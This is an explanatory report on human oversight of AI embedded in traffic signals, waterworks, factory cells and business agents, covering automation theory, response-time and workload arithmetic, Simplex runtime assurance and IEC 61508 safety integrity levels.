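# Human oversight of AI in city systems, factories and business operations

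## What embedded AI is and what overseeing it involves

Embedded AI is a learned model or AI agent that works as one component of a larger operational system, often out of sight of the people who run that system. Examples include a model that sets chemical doses in a waterworks, a model that finds parts for a factory robot to pick up, and an agent that places orders in a company's purchasing software. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the system day to day, as distinct from the vendor that built it. Human oversight is the work that operators, and sometimes outsiders such as auditors, do to notice when the AI goes wrong, check its record, and stop it or undo what it did.

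### Operational technology

Much embedded AI sits inside operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that senses and controls physical processes. The basic unit of OT is the control loop, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes in its 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*. A sensor takes a reading, such as the pressure in a pipe. A controller compares the reading with a target, called the set point, and works out a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, motor or breaker, carries it out, and the sensor measures again. In many plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs a fixed program continuously. Loops can be nested, with one supplying the set point for another, and their cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes.

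Supervisory systems coordinate the controllers. A distributed control system does this on a single site, such as a refinery. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) does it for equipment spread over a city or region, such as pumping stations or railway signals. It collects readings from the equipment, perhaps every few seconds, and displays them in a control room, where operators watch for alarms and send commands. Hazardous processes may also have a safety function, a separate protective system that brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset limit. The process can stay in a safe state without causing harm, but that state is not always "off".

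### Where AI sits

Engineers commonly sort this equipment with the Purdue model, which ranks devices and networks by their distance from the physical process. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with eight other agencies, gives examples of established and potential AI uses at each level.

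| Purdue level | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models; revealing large deviations |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory systems and screens for one process or line | Models that look for early signs of equipment faults and alert operators |
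| 3 | Site-wide systems, including archives of plant data | Forecasts of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business and enterprise networks | Agents and language models that handle workflows; joint analysis of plant and office data |

Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, according to CISA. Large language models, which respond to written instructions and can drive software agents, typically work at levels 4 and 5, possibly using data exported from the plant. The table lists examples without showing how common each use is. A model's level also doesn't determine how much influence it has. For example, an agent on the business network that reschedules maintenance affects the pumps on the plant floor without sending a command to a controller.

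### Examples from a city, a factory and an office

Boston uses AI to retime traffic signals without connecting the AI to them. Google's Green Light uses the movement of phones to infer how a signal currently runs, then proposes small changes, such as moving five seconds from one phase to another. Jascha Franklin-Hodge, the city's former Chief of Streets, describes the arrangement in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light*. Google supplies the model, and the city operates the signals. A city engineer reviews every proposal before anything changes and can reject it or restore the old timing later. Vancouver began a pilot on similar terms in July 2026 and can leave the programme on 60 days' notice, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026).

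The Hwaseong water treatment plant in South Korea gives its AI far more direct control. Shin (2025) explains in *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* that the plant's models analyse data every one to five minutes and set valve openings, chemical doses and equipment schedules across eight treatment processes. For the coagulant, a chemical that makes suspended dirt clump and settle, the software sorts the incoming water into one of ten types, then predicts a dose and applies it. Operators used to run a laboratory test, consult a reference table and set the dose by hand. Shin reports that they took more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in the water.

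BizData, a Korean company, led the contractors that supplied the Hwaseong system, according to Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*. The public water company K-water owns and runs the plant, so it presumably has the authority to stop the AI. However, neither Shin nor K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* explains how a shift team would take back control of a process.

A factory robot cell is smaller and more self-contained. In NIST's example, one controller runs the machine that works on a part, another runs the robot that loads raw stock and removes finished pieces, and a cell supervisor coordinates the two. The example contains no AI, but suppose the manufacturer adds a camera and a learned model that determines where the robot grips. The robot's maker or a specialist installer would probably supply the model, and the manufacturer would operate the cell. A worker beside the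 cell could halt the robot with an emergency stop, but correcting the model would normally require the supplier.

An AI agent with a login to business software can do a good deal of damage even without controlling machinery. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* describes agentic AI as agents that rely on language models to plan, decide and act on their own. CISA (2026) reports that organisations increasingly build such systems into mission-critical environments. If an agent can write to a company's purchasing system, one firm may supply the language model and another the agent product, while the company that issued the login is the operator. The company's administrators can stop the agent by revoking its access, and either supplier can withdraw its service, but these steps don't cancel orders that have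 already reached a seller.

### Who decides, and when

In advisory mode, the AI recommends an action, and a person or another system decides whether to take it. In closed-loop control, the AI's output changes the process directly, without separate approval for each action. (Control engineers use "closed loop" more broadly, for any process that feeds its output back into its input, including an ordinary thermostat.) Boston's signal retiming is advisory, and Hwaseong's chemical dosing is closed-loop. One site can have both. K-water says the energy management system that accompanies its automatic dosing suggests operating plans.

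Operators also move systems from one mode to the other. In August 2024, SK Ecoplant announced that the AI at its water treatment plants and incinerators, which had only suggested settings to staff, would now choose and apply them itself, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Ecoplant "AI Efficiently Manages Water Treatment Facilities and Incinerators"*. Such a change can remove the person who checked each setting while leaving the model and sensors largely unchanged.

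A second distinction is the person's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, add two arrangements. A human out of the loop takes no routine part, which they consider suitable for tasks such as balancing electrical loads within milliseconds, if other safeguards are in place. A human in command sets the goals and limits within which the AI works. They argue that one infrastructure may need several of these arrangements at once or need to switch between them as conditions change.

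Pittsburgh's Surtrac traffic signals combine two of them, with city staff on the loop for the signal timings and in command of the limits on those timings. The software recalculates the timings as often as once a second, too fast for anyone to approve each plan. In the interface Carnegie Mellon University describes, staff can watch individual intersections, receive alerts when a component such as a camera fails, and adjust the minimum and maximum length of each signal phase.

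The two distinctions do not correspond exactly. An AI can be in advisory mode with no human in the loop if a second program accepts its recommendations automatically. A human on the loop provides protection only if they have time to act. Process safety time is the engineering term for the time between a fault and the harm it will cause if nothing stops it. If that time is four minutes, even a diligent operator who needs two minutes to notice the fault, two to understand it and one to act will be too late, so an automatic safety function has to provide the protection.

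### Monitoring, auditing and correcting

Oversight consists of three tasks, which call for different information and often fall to different people.

Monitoring means noticing faults during operation, whether in the model, its inputs or the equipment around it. Green Light has to infer signal phases from vehicle movements and occasionally gets them wrong at complicated intersections. Franklin-Hodge reports that human review guards against such errors. Some of Green Light's other proposals turned out to stem from broken vehicle detectors or wrongly configured signal plans. An engineer who accepted those would have adjusted the timing and left the fault in place. Monitoring also has to catch model drift, the loss of accuracy as conditions move away from a model's training data. Shin reports that K-water's models are based on one to three years of operating data, so a flood or algal bloom worse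 than any in those years would fall outside what they were trained on.

Auditing means checking afterwards, or from outside. It needs records of what the AI received, what it produced and what people then did, as well as a measure of success. The choice of measure limits what an audit can find. Google reports to Boston on the effect of each change, and the city also engaged INRIX, a traffic analytics company, to evaluate the programme. The City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* gives an average 13.5 per cent reduction in delay, along with figures for unnecessary stops and fuel, all of which concern vehicles. Franklin-Hodge's example of a bad trade-off is a longer signal cycle near a railway station, which could help traffic but keep pedestrians waiting. An evaluation of vehicle delay alone would count that change as a success.

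Correcting means stopping the AI or undoing what it did. Rollback returns software, a model, data or settings to an earlier version or state. Boston has applied recommendations at more than a quarter of its 900 signalised intersections, and the Eno Center for Transportation reports that the city reversed changes at about a third of locations because they brought no improvement or made things worse. Reversal is easy there because the old timing plan still works and a few weeks of poor timing cause only some delay. But if a treatment plant has sent out water with the wrong dose, restoring an earlier model does not fix that water. When an effect can't be undone, the operator needs a compensating action, a new action to offset it, such as flushing the pipes or warning customers.

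### What changes with depth and scale

These tasks become harder as more AI is built into equipment. CISA observes that some OT devices now come with AI built in, and that vendors increasingly add it to their products. An operator may therefore acquire a model by buying a replacement part or installing an update. CISA advises operators to insist that vendors disclose such features and give operators control over disabling them.

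OT is difficult to update even without AI. NIST notes that both vendor and user need to test a change thoroughly, that plants often have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead, and that a single vendor usually provides support. Equipment commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computers. A learned model may need retraining many times in that period, so its operator has to choose between running an outdated model and repeatedly taking on the work and disruption of an update.

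As an AI system expands, more sites come to rely on the same model. Shin reports that K-water has extended its AI system to 43 plants, and Daily Hive puts the number of cities using Green Light at about 20. When one site finds a fault in a shared model, the vendor can fix it for all of them. But sharing also makes a common-cause failure possible, in which one event disables several components or safeguards at once. A faulty update to a shared dosing model could affect many plants on the same day, and they could not easily cover for one another. The risk is smaller with Green Light because engineers in each city review the recommendations separately.

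Operators can also lose the AI if it depends on cloud services. Some built-in AI needs an internet connection to work, and CISA warns that running AI through cloud-based SCADA can introduce delays. When the connection drops, the AI stops without anyone deciding to stop it, so the operator needs a manual fallback, meaning a way to run the service by hand or with simpler controls.

Many of these processes also have to keep running. NIST points out that rebooting, which is routine for an office computer, is usually unacceptable in OT because an interruption can halt production or cut off a service. It recommends designs that step down from full automation to an emergency mode with more operator involvement, then to fully manual operation. This requires staff who can run the process by hand. Hwaseong has 25 employees working in teams of four, with little human involvement in chemical dosing,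 according to a visit report by A1-HRD (2025), a training network of Asian waterworks. Blue Dot Network considers it a strength that the plant no longer relies on manual intervention when heavy rain muddies the water. But if the AI failed during such a storm, the team on shift would have to dose by hand in the conditions where it had the least recent practice.

### Kinds of evidence and their limits

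No single kind of evidence can establish whether human oversight of these systems works. Theories of human attention and skill explain why a supervisor might miss a fault, but they don't give the probability of it happening. Engineering standards list what specialists believe a system should have, which a given plant may lack. Technical tests measure how well an alarm, log or rollback performs under conditions the testers chose. Experiments with people come closest to isolating a cause, because researchers can vary one thing at a time, but the participants are often volunteers at a simulator who meet more faults in an hour than an operator might see in a year.

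Evidence from real operations has different gaps. Accident investigators can reconstruct a failure in detail, but they rarely study cases where someone noticed the problem in time. Injury records cover many workplaces but seldom identify the software involved. Incident reports depend on who chose to report, so a rising count may reflect more failures or more willingness to report them. Auditors see only what the organisation chooses or is legally required to show them. Field researchers can watch operators at work, but usually at only a few sites. Surveys reach many more people but rely on their own assessments of their skills.

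Figures from operators and vendors need particular care because both have an interest in success. Blue Dot Network lists a 14 per cent cut in chemical use at the Hwaseong plant, while K-water itself claims a cut of more than 4 per cent in chemical costs. The two figures may measure different things over different periods, but neither source gives enough detail to reconcile them.

Much of the most thorough evidence comes from automation without AI, such as autopilots and conventional plant controls, which investigators and psychologists have studied for decades. This evidence applies to AI to the extent that the person's job is the same, with long periods of watching followed by a sudden need to act. It is less useful for understanding faults peculiar to learned models, such as drift. A failed system may also contain AI that didn't cause the failure, so it is sound to blame the AI only where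 investigators or the operator have traced the failure to it.

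## Theories of why people supervise automation badly

Most theories of how people supervise machines come from chemical works, power stations and aircraft that contained no AI. Some attribute poor supervision to the supervisor's job, others to the design of the whole plant, and others to the information and controls the supervisor is given.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation takes away the practice operators need to watch a process plant's automatic controls and take over when they go wrong. The plant's designer may think people are unreliable and try to remove them, but these two tasks are usually left to people because the designer couldn't work out how to automate them.

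Taking over from an automated system is partly a manual skill. Experienced operators change a process with few actions, and its output moves smoothly to the new level. Beginners overshoot and correct, so the output swings around the target. Because the skill fades without use, someone who has spent years watching a screen may handle the plant like a beginner. Operators also tend to take over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

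The operator also needs to understand how the process generally behaves and know what it is doing at that moment. People build the general understanding by controlling the process and seeing the results. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn the current state of the process. An operator who takes over suddenly must act without this knowledge. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Waterworks may now be in the same position if their staff learned to dose chemicals by hand before software took over.

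Watching an automated system is also hard. Laboratory studies found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect faults, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic controls can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a controller keeps opening a valve to maintain the pressure in a leaking pipe, the pressure will look steady until the valve is fully open.

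A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge thought this part of the job was impossible, because the operator can't repeat the calculation in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Her argument assumed that someone could at least specify the program's rules, but a learned model may have no such rules to check against.

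Bainbridge's paper is a short argument built on other people's studies, not all of which favour manual control. In research she cites, people managed a single control loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. Her argument is also weaker where people still use their judgement every day, as Boston's signal engineers do, or stay in practice by dealing with frequent alarms. The problem is therefore worst where automation seldom fails, and she concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

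### Perrow's normal accidents

Training helps only if someone can understand the emergency while it is happening. The organisational theorist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that in some plants nobody can. He developed this argument into Normal Accident Theory, which rests on two properties of a system. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. Tight coupling means that a disturbance spreads quickly, with little slack to absorb it.

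The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* illustrates the difference. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so a failure is easy to understand even if nobody can stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another dean can stand in for an absent one. Nuclear and chemical plants are complex and tightly coupled. According to the theory, small failures in such a plant will sooner or later combine in a way nobody foresaw and spread before anyone understands them.

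At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, four failures coincided, each of which the staff could have handled on its own. Operators saw pressure rising in one part of the cooling system and cut back the emergency water, as they had been trained to do, but the reactor core was losing coolant. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and more than half the core melted. Perrow held that operators in such an accident usually assume that something familiar is happening and act accordingly. Warnings seldom correct this assumption, because alarms far outnumber real accidents. Operators at an Ohio plant had made the same mistake in September 1977, and an engineer's memo about it circulated inside the reactor's manufacturer but never reached Three Mile Island.

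The theory also makes it hard to decide who should be in charge. Tightly coupled systems need a fast response from the centre, but only people close to the equipment may understand an odd combination of small faults. For example, a central team could withdraw a faulty dosing model from dozens of waterworks at once, but would probably know less than local staff about the water at each site.

The main objection to Perrow's theory is that it is too pessimistic. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept that complexity and tight coupling increase risk, but object that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy (spare or backup equipment). Redundancy can add complexity and even cause accidents. In 1966 a piece of metal fitted as an extra safety feature in a Michigan reactor broke off and blocked the coolant. But engineers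 can also remove a hazard, isolate parts that don't need to interact, or fit interlocks, which block dangerous combinations of actions. They argue that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the airspace into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes.

The theory also covers fewer accidents than its name suggests. *Accidents, Normal* attributes the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl to large, avoidable mistakes, and classes assembly lines and most manufacturing as simple systems. The theory therefore explains little about a single robot cell, but it is more relevant where AI links processes that staff used to run separately, as at Hwaseong.

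### Leveson's control view

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, starts from accidents in which every part worked. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* proposes a model called STAMP, which treats safety as a problem of control. People and machines keep a system safe by holding it within certain limits, and each acts on a picture of the process formed from feedback. If the feedback is missing or the picture is out of date, an accident can occur "even though nothing failed", as Leveson told the trade magazine Control. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, likewise says in its guidance that components that are reliable in isolation may interact in ways that erode safety.

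Suppose a waterworks technician follows procedure and uses clean water to rinse the sensor that measures how cloudy the incoming river water is. The sensor correctly reports clear water, and the dosing model correctly cuts the coagulant. But the model receives no signal that the sensor is out of service, because nobody designed one, so the river water gets too little coagulant. The operator on shift sees the same clear reading and has no reason to intervene. Telling the operator to pay closer attention would not help, because the system provides no feedback that the sensor is out of service.

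Engineers apply the model through a hazard analysis called STPA. They map who or what controls each part of the system, then ask how each command could cause harm if a controller gave it, withheld it or mistimed it. Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and that their assumptions about what causes accidents are no longer complete. STPA can include managers and regulators as well as machines, so it can detect slow changes, such as a maintenance team skipping more and more checks to save money.

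The main objection is that STPA takes a lot of expert time and does not produce accident probabilities. Analysts might find the missing sensor signal without learning whether the plant should spend its money on that signal or on a second operator. Hindsight is also a danger, since an investigator who looks for missing feedback after an accident will nearly always find some.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

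In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person overseeing a system is effective if and only if they meet four conditions. The table applies these conditions to an invented waterworks where AI doses the water under closed-loop control. Each row covers one condition and assumes the other three are met.

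| Condition | What it requires | How it could fail alone |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can make a real difference to the system or its effects | The operator presses "stop AI", but the button only closes the AI's screen while the controller keeps applying the wrong dose |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the situation and how to reduce the risk | The manual override works, but a dirty sensor makes the water look normal |
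| Self-control | The person can choose a course of action and carry it out | The operator reads the alarm and knows which button to press, but falls asleep at the end of a double shift |
| Fitting intentions | The person wants to do the job properly | The operator sees that the dose is too low but leaves it alone to earn a bonus for saving chemicals |

The faulty button is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, a control that only seems to give the person influence. One failure often leads to another. They describe a fleet of autonomous vehicles so uneventful to oversee that a normal person's mind wanders. The person first loses self-control and then loses track of the fleet. Reliable automation also encourages automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid when it is wrong or to miss problems it does not flag. Experimenters have measured this bias, but the four conditions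 alone cannot predict its size.

Some remedies improve one condition but worsen another. Making operators answer for their decisions may keep them attentive. But if they must file a report after every override, they may accept a doubtful output to avoid justifying themselves.

Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three conditions make a person morally responsible, so a company that gives an operator no working override cannot fairly blame that operator for failing to use it. People in that position seem to agree. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and perceived a weaker causal link to a drone crash, than those who had one.

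The conditions are vague on purpose. A person needs "sufficient" knowledge and power, and what is sufficient depends on the job. People can therefore use the conditions to find what an arrangement lacks, but not to establish that it is good enough. The conditions are also hard to refute, because anyone who fails to prevent a harm can be said to have lacked one of them.

### Oversight spread over several roles

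Few people could meet all four conditions for every kind of fault. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides oversight into at least three layers. At the waterworks, the real-time layer would be the shift operator, who can override a single dose. The systemic layer might be a process engineer who studies several weeks of doses, notices model drift and arranges retraining. The compliance layer would be an officer who checks the records against water-quality rules and can demand changes. One person may fill more than one of these roles.

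Every layer follows the same loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. The layers also pass problems to one another. If the operator keeps correcting the same error, the engineer needs to know, because only the engineer can have the model changed.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, this revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the work to the other. The exercise showed that specialists could use the template to identify some problems, but it did not measure whether organisations that use the template prevent more harm.

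They also acknowledge that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting models or agents, so these systems may need limits built in before deployment. The slower layers of oversight can't replace real-time oversight in an emergency. An engineer who reviews doses once a month may prevent later errors, but stopping an error today depends on the operator or an automatic safeguard.

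### The timing condition

For a person to prevent harm from a fault, four steps must together take less than the process safety time:

detection + diagnosis + decision + action < process safety time

Timing starts when the fault begins, which may be well before anyone could see it. The time for action includes how long the process takes to respond.

Suppose a dosing fault will cause harm after 12 minutes. The operator takes 2 minutes to notice it, 4 to find the cause, 5 to decide what to do and 3 to correct the dose. None of these steps is obviously slow, but they add up to 14 minutes, so the correction comes 2 minutes too late.

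Even an alarm that detected the fault instantly would not be enough, because the other three steps would take exactly 12 minutes and leave no margin. If the 5 minutes for the decision include a call to a manager, letting the operator act alone might save 3 of them and reduce the total to 11. Alternatively, the process could be put into a safe state first and the fault diagnosed afterwards. That would remove the 4 minutes of diagnosis and reduce the total to 10, but it works only if a safe state is available and its consequences are acceptable. Shutting down a waterworks at every doubtful reading, for example, would create a different danger by cutting off the water supply.

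These totals describe one response by one operator. If responses average 11 minutes but range from 8 to 15, some will still be too late, so a designer needs to know how long the slow ones take. Automatic controls add to the delay when they compensate for a fault and hide it. If they hide it for the first 5 minutes, an operator who reacts 2 minutes after the first visible sign has already used 7 minutes, and the original 14-minute response takes 19.

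Bainbridge made a similar distinction between human and automatic protection. Manual shutdown is usable if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. She argued that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. For cases in between, operators can "buy time" with thoroughly practised responses, but these require frequent training on a realistic simulator.

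### The workload condition

An operator who can handle one fault quickly enough may still fail when many arrive together. A team that supports many machines must be able to keep up with requests during a disturbance, when they can arrive far faster than average.

If 1,000 delivery robots each ask for human help once every two hours because they are unsure what to do, the fleet sends 500 requests an hour. Each request takes 30 seconds, so one person can handle 120 an hour and a staff of ten can handle 1,200. The staff would be busy about 42 per cent of the time, and a manager might reasonably conclude that there are too many of them.

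Then a power cut turns off the city's traffic signals, and every robot begins requesting help once every six minutes. The fleet sends 10,000 requests an hour, but the staff can handle only 1,200, so the backlog grows by 8,800 an hour. Keeping up would take 84 people. If the surge lasts an hour and demand then returns to normal, the team can clear only 700 backlogged requests an hour and needs more than 12 hours to catch up.

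The team would have fallen behind in a much milder disturbance, once each robot requested help more than once every 50 minutes. Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that requests still take 30 seconds to handle in unfamiliar conditions and that nobody tires or takes a break.

Waiting in a queue also uses up the time available to respond to each request. If the staff answer requests in order, a new request waits more than 12 minutes once 240 are ahead of it. In this example the backlog reaches 240 in under 100 seconds. A request with a 12-minute process safety time would then miss its deadline before anyone looked at it.

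The normal figures are misleading because they come from hours when the robots have unrelated problems. A shared disturbance gives all the robots the same problem at once, which creates a backlog. Robotaxi operators have had such backlogs on real streets. Control room operators face the same strain during an alarm flood, when more alarms arrive in a short time than they can deal with.

### Better interfaces, teams and safeguards

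Defenders of human oversight can accept much of this and reply that it describes badly designed jobs. Sterz and colleagues cite cases where operators caught automated errors, and research on what helps them do so. For instance, training can include deliberate system errors, and reviewers can form their own view before they see the AI's.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held workshops where computer scientists and psychologists oversaw an AI that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's weak points or concentrate on borderline cases, and they wanted clear responsibilities and contact with other overseers. The workshops produced paper designs for better interfaces and 12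 design considerations. The study supports the view that the interface and the job affect how people oversee AI, but paper designs can't show that anyone would catch more errors, and grading tests is very different from running a plant.

Software can reduce the load by deciding which cases a person needs to see. In one method that Sterz and colleagues describe, the software produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. It acts alone if the set holds a single answer, and otherwise a person chooses from the set. This has improved accuracy on certain tasks. For ten people to keep up with the delivery robots, however, such software would have to settle at least 88 per cent of requests without human help during a power cut, when its training data might be least relevant.

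A larger team can bring new perspectives as well as more help with the work. About two hours into the accident at Three Mile Island, a newcomer's insight kept the rest of the core from melting. But a second person helps less if each relies on the other, as the hiring example suggests, and on-call staff have to arrive in time.

Machine safeguards can ease both limits. If each robot can stop somewhere harmless while it waits, a backlog causes delays instead of collisions. At the waterworks, an independent limit on the dose could prevent the worst outcomes while the operator looks for the cause. Dulac and colleagues would go further and remove hazards from the design, so that fewer emergencies depend on how quickly someone responds. People still have to test and maintain the safeguards, and a thousand robots parked on pavements and at crossings could block an ambulance.

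Checking whether a real installation meets the timing and workload conditions requires measurements that theory can't supply. A waterworks would need to know how long its own operators take to respond on a bad night, and the robot company would need to know how many requests arrive during a citywide power cut. Bainbridge predicts that unused skills fade but gives no rate, so a manager would need field data on skill loss to decide whether to schedule manual practice every week or every year.

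The theories also do not show whether a person and an AI together will outperform the AI alone. An operator may correct some of the AI's bad doses and spoil some good ones, and the balance could differ from plant to plant. Even with complete figures, people would still have to decide how much risk to accept in return for cheaper or faster service. Dulac and colleagues regard that as partly a moral and political question, which engineers can inform but not answer.

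## Safety standards and official guidance on limiting and stopping AI

Engineers cannot test a learned model on every input it might receive, so they limit what it can do. They surround it with simpler components they can verify, so that a model error wastes some money or chemicals but doesn't hurt anyone. Most of these methods come from conventional automation, and engineers are now adapting them to AI.

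### Four layers around an AI controller

Suppose the invented waterworks, where an AI doses the coagulant, also has a storage tank that can supply the town for six hours if treatment stops. A layered design would work as follows.

1. The AI reads the sensors and proposes a dose, say 12 milligrams per litre.
2. A checker compares the proposal with fixed limits. Engineers have set a range of 20 to 60 milligrams, so the checker rejects it.
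3. A simpler controller takes over. It looks up a dose in a table according to how cloudy the river water is. This wastes some coagulant, but an engineer can check every line of the table.
4. An independent safety function measures the cloudiness of the treated water with its own sensor. If the reading crosses a limit, it closes the outlet valve, whatever the other components are doing, and the town draws on the tank.

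The checker can reject an extreme dose but can't detect a wrong dose within the permitted range. If the river needs 45 milligrams and the AI proposes 25, the proposal passes, and only the fourth layer can keep badly treated water from reaching the town. That layer therefore needs its own sensor. The freshly rinsed river sensor from the earlier example would give both the AI and the lookup table a false reading, but the outlet sensor would still show cloudy water. Closing the valve also gives the operator six hours, instead of a few minutes, to find the cause.

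### The Simplex architecture

Engineers call the first three layers a Simplex architecture. It has a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally devised it to test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it was running. It is a form of runtime assurance, which means checking a system as it operates because proof beforehand is incomplete.

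The safe controller only has to keep the process safe or bring it back to safety, so it does not have to perform as well as the AI. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority, meaning that the learned controller may be the most capable component but controls the equipment only while the monitor allows it to.

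The monitor has to switch early enough for the safe controller to succeed. Suppose a tank overflows at 100 centimetres, the water can rise 2 centimetres a minute, the monitor checks the level once a minute, and the inlet valve takes three minutes to close. In the worst case, the water rises 8 centimetres in the four minutes between the last acceptable reading and the valve closing, so the monitor must switch at 92 centimetres. Switching at 80 would leave more margin but would more often take control from the AI unnecessarily.

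Auto GCAS, a system in service, works this way without AI. It takes over from a fighter pilot who is about to fly into the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that its safe controller is a fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull. The same manoeuvre nearly always gets an aircraft out of that danger, but a chemical plant may have no single action that is safe from every starting point.

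A provably safe backup controller can be hard to build. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) presents a design proven to guarantee safety even if nobody has verified the main controller or the backup. Designs of this kind check the backup plan while the system runs and keep the latest safe plan ready for use. The checking software must then be proven correct instead of the backup controller, and it needs an accurate model of the equipment.

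The handover itself can cause trouble. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) treats the command sent to the equipment as a weighted sum:

command = W₁ × AI's command + W₂ × safe controller's command

In ordinary Simplex, the weights on the AI and the safe controller jump from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1, which can jolt the equipment. The paper proposes adjusting them continuously. If the AI would set a dose of 50 and the safe controller 30, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give 45. Blending suits chemical dosing better than steering, because if one controller would pass an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, the averaged path could hit it.

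Designers also have to decide when the AI gets control back from the safe controller. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design it never does. Their version retrains the neural controller while the safe one is in charge, then returns control to it. They applied it to a ground rover and an artificial pancreas, among other systems. Automatic return keeps performance high, but the operator could fail to notice that the model is getting worse. A waterworks would want an alert at every switch, and perhaps a rule that a person must approve the return after the third switch in a week.

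### Safety integrity levels

The fourth layer has to work when everything else has failed, so engineers set a target for its reliability. The main standard, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers safety functions that use electrical, electronic or programmable equipment. Engineers analyse the hazards, decide how much risk is acceptable and choose one of four safety integrity levels (SILs) to match (Lundteigen, *Functional Safety*, 2026).

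| Level | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure each time the function has to act | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A demand is an occasion when the safety function has to act. The manufacturer PR electronics puts the boundary between low and high demand at one demand a year. A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a complete safety function, including its sensor, logic and valve, so a vendor can't give a SIL to an AI model alone.

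For software, the figures are mostly targets rather than measurements. To show by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that a function fails less than once in 10 million hours, engineers would need about 30 million hours without a failure, or some 3,400 years on one installation. According to the draft third edition of part 1, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), nobody can generally calculate the probability of systematic failures, which come from mistakes in design or operation. Developers may still claim to have met the target if they meet all the standard's requirements. A SIL 3 rating on software is therefore mainly evidence of a strict development process.

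The draft also does not cover human factors in detail, although it accepts that a person can be part of a safety-related system. A plant that counts an operator's response to an alarm as one of its protections therefore needs evidence from elsewhere that the operator will respond in time.

### How IEC 61508 treats AI

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010 and contains little on AI. Its software part has a table of design techniques with one AI entry, for using AI to correct faults. *AI at work* (2021) notes that this technique is "neither recommended nor not recommended" at safety integrity level (SIL) 1. From SIL 2 upwards it is not recommended. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) lists the reasons, including that AI may make software harder to understand, predict and test. The paper describes the related standards for railways, process plants and machinery as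 equally rigid.

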